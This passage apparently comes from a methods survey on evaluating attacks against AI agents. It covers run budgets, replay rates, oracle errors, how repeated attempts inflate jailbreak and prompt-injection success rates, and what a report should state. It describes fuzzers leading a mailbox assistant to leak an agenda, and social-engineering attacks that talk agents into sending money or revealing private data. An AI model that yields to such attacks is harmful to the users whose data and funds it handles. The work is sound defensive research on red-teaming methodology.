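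For an earlier Gray Swan challenge, Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports both an attack success rate of 100% and one policy violation in every 25 chats, which is 4%. Both figures are correct, because the first describes what a crowd achieves with a very large budget and the second is the rate per chat.

### Dividing 1,000 runs

A tester with suspected failures to investigate has to decide how many to pursue and how many runs to give each. Suppose the budget is 1,000 runs. Half of the suspected failures have a trigger probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.01, but the tester can't tell which are which. The runs are independent, so the formulas for repeated runs apply. The tester could run 100 of the suspected failures ten times each, or ten of them 100 times each.

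| | 100 targets, 10 runs each | 10 targets, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Common failures found | 44.6 of 50 | 5.0 of 5 |
| Rare failures found | 4.8 of 50 | 3.2 of 5 |
| Total found | 49.4 | 8.2 |
| Share of rare failures found | 10% | 63% |

The broad plan finds six times as many failures, including more of the rare ones, because it looks for ten times as many. But it misses 90% of the rare failures on its list, so a developer who reads "no failure found" next to a target learns almost nothing about whether a rare one exists. The deep plan's results are much more reliable for each of its ten targets, but it doesn't test the other 90. It makes sense if those ten include the failures that would do the most damage, such as a transfer of money.

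Stopping at each target's first hit reduces the broad plan from 1,000 runs to about 701 and the deep plan to about 342, with the same findings. The deep plan saves more because finding a common failure takes only five runs on average, out of the 100 set aside for it.

The gain from the saved runs depends on whether there are more targets to test. If there are only 100, the tester can go through them in rounds, giving one run to each target that is still open. The budget then lasts 16 rounds and yields about 56 findings instead of 49. If there are always more targets, the results are as follows.

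| Stopping at the first hit | At most 10 runs per target | At most 100 runs per target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets tested | 143 | 29 |
| Total found | 70 | 24 |
| Rare failures found | 6.8 | 9.3 |

The deep plan now finds a larger number of rare failures than the broad one, as well as a larger share. Once dealing with common failures uses little of its budget, most of the budget goes to the rare ones.

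The cost of preparing a target, which includes writing the oracle, setting up the mailbox and producing a first seed, also favours depth. If preparing each target costs at least as much as six runs, the deep plan finds more rare failures for the same money, even without stopping early.

Checking the findings also requires runs. If the tester reruns every successful input 20 times to estimate its replay rate, the 49 findings of the original broad plan require about 980 further runs, nearly as many as the search itself. The eight findings of the deep plan require about 160.

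## Repeated runs and the validity of reported success rates

Rerunning a finding 20 times measures only how often that input works. A tester could instead use those runs to repeat the whole search, or to retry the saved inputs after the developer changes the agent. The word "reproducible" in a report can refer to any of these three kinds of repetition.

### Three kinds of repetition

Suppose a campaign against the mailbox assistant has produced a message that leaks the agenda.

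| Repetition | What stays the same | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a finding | the message, the agent and the starting mailbox | how often this message works |
| Repeat of the campaign | the agent, the fuzzer, its seeds and its budget | how much the search depends on luck |
| Retest after a change | the saved messages | whether known attacks work on the new version |

A message with a high replay rate may come from a lucky rewording that the fuzzer produces in only one campaign out of ten, so another campaign may not find it. In other cases, every campaign finds some leak, but each time through a different message that rarely works twice.

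The number of runs a retest needs depends on the replay rate before the change. If the message used to work in 80% of runs, two misses in a row are fairly good evidence that something has changed, because an unchanged agent would produce them only 4% of the time. Similar evidence takes 14 misses in a row if the message worked in 20% of runs, and 299 if it worked in 1%. A developer who never measured the old rate can't tell how strong the evidence from three misses is.

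Retesting with saved messages covers only those messages, even if none of them succeeds. VeriGrey's new searches got past a defence of the kind that had stopped most of AgentVigil's old templates. After a change, the tester should therefore both replay the old findings and run a new campaign.

The model can change without any action by the developer. In the AgentVigil experiments, the newer version of o3-mini was easier to attack than the older one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for version-locked evaluation, in which testers use the same exact model version for a series of measurements. This works only while the provider keeps that version available.

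### How a single run selects lucky findings

A fuzzer that runs each mutant once and saves the hits fills part of its list with luck. Suppose it writes 1,000 messages, of which 10 are strong, with a trigger probability of 0.8, and 990 are weak, with 0.01. On average, 8 strong messages and 9.9 weak ones leak the agenda, so the fuzzer saves about 18. Each has a success on record, but their average replay rate is only

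$$\frac{8\times0.8+9.9\times0.01}{17.9}\approx 36\%$$

Three replays of each saved message separate the two groups quite well, if the tester doesn't ask for too much.

| Rule for keeping a finding | Strong findings kept | Weak findings kept |
|---|---|---|
| No replays | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| At least one hit in three replays | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| At least two hits | 7.2 | almost none |
| Three hits | 4.1 | almost none |

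One hit is enough here because a weak message has only a 3% chance of producing one. The strictest rule rejects almost half of the strong findings, for the same reason that the five-of-five rule rejects many inputs that usually work. Real campaigns also contain messages between these extremes, and one with a trigger probability of 0.3 would pass the loosest rule about two thirds of the time.

The replays take 54 runs, about 5% of the original campaign. Running every message three times from the start would take 3,000 runs. If the budget stayed at 1,000, the fuzzer could try only 333 messages, about three of them strong. But replaying only the hits can't recover the two strong messages that missed on their only run. Running all 982 misses once more would recover 1.6 of those two on average, along with almost ten more weak messages.

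The four messages that succeed in all three replays have a recorded success rate of 100% but a true rate of 80%. The rule kept them because they happened to succeed each time. A tester who uses replays to choose findings therefore needs fresh runs to estimate how often those findings work.

### Whether to keep unstable findings

Developers have good reasons to want failures that recur. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) notes that a fuzzer produces a concrete input that developers can use to confirm, reproduce and debug a problem. A message that triggers a failure only once in 100 runs is hard to use this way. At AgentFuzz's pace of 85 seconds per run, the 299 failure-free runs needed to support a claim that the problem is fixed would take about seven hours.

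An attacker who can send the same weak message enough times will probably succeed at least once. Even sent once each, the 990 weak messages cause 9.9 leaks on average, more than the 8 from the strong ones, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which will work. A filter that keeps only repeatable findings therefore leaves about half of the risk out of the report.

The risk is smaller where the service blocks an attacker after a few attempts. It seems sensible to list unstable findings separately, with the number of hits and replays for each, and to start by investigating those that would do serious harm.

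The developer can sometimes fix such a failure without reproducing it. The trace of the single hit contains the call that sent the agenda, so the developer can add a check to the send tool and test it on this recorded call as often as necessary, without running the model. This does not test every route by which the model might leak the agenda.

### Rerunning every attack

Most fuzzers never measure the trigger probabilities of the inputs that missed. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured them for every attack in a set of 384 by running each one 50 times, for a total of 19,200 evaluations. One instance of GPT-4o wrote the attacks, a second played the application under attack, and a third judged the replies. The test covered only single replies, with no tools.

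Many attacks had success rates close to zero, and others had a range of higher rates. With one try each, some of the weak attacks would have counted as successes and some of the strong ones as failures. Freenor and colleagues point out that the expected average success rate over all attacks is the same however often each one runs. Running 19,200 different attacks once each would have estimated that average more precisely, but repeated runs are useful for finding out which attacks work.

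Freenor and colleagues acknowledge that under a fixed budget, each repeat takes the place of a new attack. They chose 50 repeats mainly to limit computation and report that further repeats hardly changed the estimates. But for a single attack that works half the time, the 95% margin of error after 50 runs is still about ±14 percentage points.

They also used the rates as feedback. They looked for pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different success rates, and showed these to a model, which wrote an addition to the attack generator's instructions. The new generator produced more attacks with high success rates than the original. It also did better than a generator built from pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single try.

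Trying each attack only once often makes equally effective attacks look different. If two attacks each succeed half the time, their outcomes will differ in half of all single-try comparisons. With 50 runs each, their measured success rates would differ by at least 30 percentage points in fewer than 1% of comparisons.

The comparison doesn't show how best to use a fixed budget of runs, though, because the method with repeats used 50 results per attack and the single-try method used one. Freenor and colleagues didn't test whether the single-try method would do as well if it could use the saved runs on thousands of new attacks.

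### More attempts measure something else

The chance that one attempt succeeds differs from the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds, even if both appear in a table as "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing the two to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. Their examples come from chatbot jailbreaks, but the argument applies to agents too.

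In one published comparison, a method that varies the model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older method succeeded on 31%. The first method generated 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and picked the most promising one. The older method got one reply per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

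Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the settings mattered by generating 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting, using two Llama 2 models. The success rate of a single reply stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature across the whole range. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from almost no chance to a small chance per reply, which can be enough to make at least one success in 49 replies likely.

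They also tested an attacker with no jailbreak method, sending 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the strongest reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Even so, much of the methods' apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

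The corresponding control for an agent fuzzer is to rerun the unchanged seeds, using the same number of runs as the fuzzer. The AgentVigil experiments do not include this control. If a fuzzer reaches 70% of its goals and rerunning the unchanged seeds reaches 65%, mutation and feedback together have added five percentage points.

A comparison can also fail because the goals aren't harmful. In the set of 160 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests in the political activity category, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. If many users would happily accept an attacker's goal, including it in an agent test would inflate the success rate in the same way.

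### Three runs of a social-engineering test

Few studies of agents measure how much their results vary between repetitions. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) does so for a small part of its benchmark. The full benchmark has 320 tasks in which a language model poses as a relative, a colleague or someone else with a plausible request, and tries to talk an agent into sending money or revealing private data. The attacker adapts to the agent's replies, so each run resembles a short search. A program decides from the environment's logs whether the attack succeeded.

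The main study comprised more than 8,000 runs. He and colleagues repeated six combinations of model and condition three times.

| Model | Condition | Mean success rate | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Social apps, agent can verify claims | 13.3% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent's own funds, accomplices confirm the story | 33.3% | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | Social apps, agent can verify claims | 13.3% | 5.8 |
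| GLM-5 | Agent's own funds, accomplices confirm the story | 11.1% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Social apps, agent can verify claims | 53.3% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent's own funds, accomplices confirm the story | 38.9% | 9.6 |

The average standard deviation is 7.1 points, but the printed values fit sets of only ten tasks in the first condition and six in the second. If the sets are that small, one changed outcome would move the rate by 10 or 17 points, so a few changed outcomes could produce a deviation of this size. The standard deviation of zero would mean only that two of six attacks succeeded in each of three repetitions, possibly not the same two, so it doesn't prove that the agent behaves identically every time.

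He and colleagues argue that the full set of tasks is large enough to give stable averages. This is reasonable for large differences. If the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, a spread of 7 points on about eight tasks becomes roughly 1.6 points on the 160 Chinese tasks. The gap between Qwen3-8B at 84.3% and GPT-6 at 16.9% is far too large for this spread to explain, but GPT-6's rate is only 1.2 points lower than GPT-5.4's, or 27 successful attacks against 29. Another repetition could easily reverse their order.

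### Oracle errors in a long search

A long search gives a faulty oracle many chances to fire. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of runs that end in the failure, $t$ the share of real failures that the oracle detects, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The expected success rate in the report is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still rank them wrongly. In their example, both systems fail half the time and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each. But the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, so the measured failure rate is 60% for one ($t=0.9$, $f=0.3$) and 46% for the other ($t=0.76$, $f=0.16$).

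A fuzzer makes false alarms much more serious if it stops at the first hit. Suppose that a goal is impossible for the mailbox assistant, and that the oracle flags 1% of harmless runs. If those errors are independent, a search of up to 100 runs will report success with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

With 50 impossible goals, the report would list about 32 of them as reached. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% in a campaign of 1,000 runs would require an error rate of about one in 20,000. Demonstrating that rate directly would take nearly 60,000 harmless runs without an alarm, so checking the hits is more practical.

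Replays remove most random false alarms. In the example with 1,000 messages, an oracle with a 1% error rate would add about ten false findings to the 18 real ones, and on average only 0.3 of the ten would be flagged again at least once in three replays. Consistent errors are harder to remove. If a refusal quotes the attacker's text, a judge model may mistake it for obedience on every run. The attacker's message would then have a replay rate of 100% and go to the top of the list.

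Feedback can then lead the fuzzer to write more messages of this kind, because the oracle rewards them. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the general pattern, in which selecting for a measurable proxy exposes the gap between the proxy and what it is supposed to measure. More runs with the same oracle don't help, so the tester needs different evidence for each saved finding, such as the outbox of the test mail server or a person's review of the trace.

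An oracle can also miss failures either randomly or systematically. If it misses one leak in five at random, a message that works 80% of the time will appear to work 64% of the time. If it can't detect leaks through calendar invitations, it will report none of them, no matter how long the search runs.

### Advice from classical fuzzing

Researchers who test ordinary software have dealt with variation between campaigns for much longer. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found that 17 didn't mention the number of trials, which probably means there was only one. In their own experiments, they compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version of it, generally running at least 30 campaigns of 24 hours for each configuration.

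On one program, a single AFL campaign found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast campaign found about 800, but the medians over 30 campaigns were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Anyone who had seen only those two campaigns would have picked the wrong fuzzer. On another program, 30 campaigns weren't enough to establish a difference between medians of 51 and 39. The result also depended on when the campaigns stopped. With one set of seeds, AFLFast was ahead after six hours and AFL was ahead after 24 hours, and both differences were statistically significant.

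They recommend many trials, a statistical test, campaigns of at least 24 hours, and plots of performance over time. The Mann-Whitney U test is a common choice. It ranks all the results together and calculates how often equally good fuzzers would produce a ranking at least as uneven. With three campaigns per fuzzer, as in the U-Fuzz experiments, one of two equally good fuzzers would outrank the other in every campaign 10% of the time, so a single comparison can't reach the usual 5% significance level. With four campaigns each, this probability falls to 2.9%.

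Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, say that a fuzzing evaluation should ideally run ten or more trials. Of the 150 papers they reviewed from leading conferences, 55% used fewer in at least one experiment, 63% ran no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, propose to judge whether a campaign has run long enough by how far its rate of bug-triggering executions still is from the long-run rate, instead of relying on a fixed duration such as the usual 24 hours. A campaign of 100 agent runs in which only a few triggered a bug would give a poor estimate of the long-run rate.

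Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results of eight papers. One of these papers proposed an evolutionary algorithm for choosing mutations. When Schloegel and colleagues replaced the algorithm's choices with random ones, they found no statistically significant difference in performance. Agent fuzzers with elaborate scoring formulas need the same comparison against random choices.

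Repeating a campaign doesn't correct a misleading measure of success. Klees and colleagues found that nine patches fixed the bugs behind 57,142 crashing inputs that had been counted as unique. Counting CVEs instead is an imperfect remedy. Of the 339 CVEs that Schloegel and colleagues examined, only 43% were valid and at least acknowledged by the developers.

### How much repetition agents allow

Most teams cannot carry out 30 repetitions of a large agent benchmark. At 85 seconds per run, 30 repetitions of the VeriGrey comparison could take almost five years if the runs were sequential.

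Cost and running time are weaker reasons for skipping repeated runs in smaller studies. Ten repetitions of the AgentFuzz experiment would have cost no more than $1,380 in model calls, and 20 machines could have finished them in about a day and a half.

The right kind of repetition also depends on the claim. For comparing two fuzzers' average performance over many tasks, it is generally better to add tasks before adding repeats. VeriGrey's 97 user tasks allow a task-by-task comparison even with one campaign on each. A claim about one agent needs repeated campaigns on that agent, so more AgentDojo tasks wouldn't strengthen the evidence for VeriGrey's small lead on Gemini CLI.

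Testing a single agent with two fuzzers, using five campaigns of 100 runs for each fuzzer, takes 1,000 runs, or about 24 hours at the same speed. If every campaign of one fuzzer beats every campaign of the other, chance is an unlikely explanation, because equally effective fuzzers would produce a split this complete only 0.8% of the time. Smaller differences may remain unresolved, in which case the report should list all ten results instead of naming a winner.

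### What a report must state

For each attack result in their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded the target model, the judge, the attacker's assumed access and the number of attempts. Where a paper left out such details, they kept only a narrower claim without the reported figure. A report on an agent fuzzer needs a few more details. The entries below are invented examples for a campaign like the one with 1,000 messages.

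| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of success | A message that leaked the agenda once in the search and at least once in three replays; 8 of 1,000 messages qualified |
| Attempts | 1,000 messages, one run each, plus 54 replays to select findings |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 1,000 messages, whatever the result |
| Replays | 20 fresh runs of each selected message, with hits listed separately: 17, 15, 16 and so on |
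| Campaign repeats | Five campaigns from the same seeds, with 8, 6, 9, 7 and 8 findings |
| Model version | Dated version and settings of every model, versions of the agent and its tools, test dates |
| Oracle error | No alarms in 300 harmless runs; 2 misses in 50 planted leaks |
| Full cost | Tokens for each model, money, running time and hours of human work, including preparation and replays |

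ChainFuzzer's report is much harder to interpret without the replay entry, because readers can't tell how often its 365 findings recur. The cost entry needs to include preparation because leaving it out can favour one tool. Schloegel and colleagues found four papers in which the new fuzzer got extra time for tasks such as analysing the code before running under the same time limit as its competitors.

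The oracle's errors may differ between models and kinds of attack, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting them separately for each. They also found that readers can rarely correct a poorly defined success rate unless the original team kept very detailed logs. A file with one line per run, giving the input, model version, oracle's verdict and cost, would let readers calculate the success rate for a different number of attempts.
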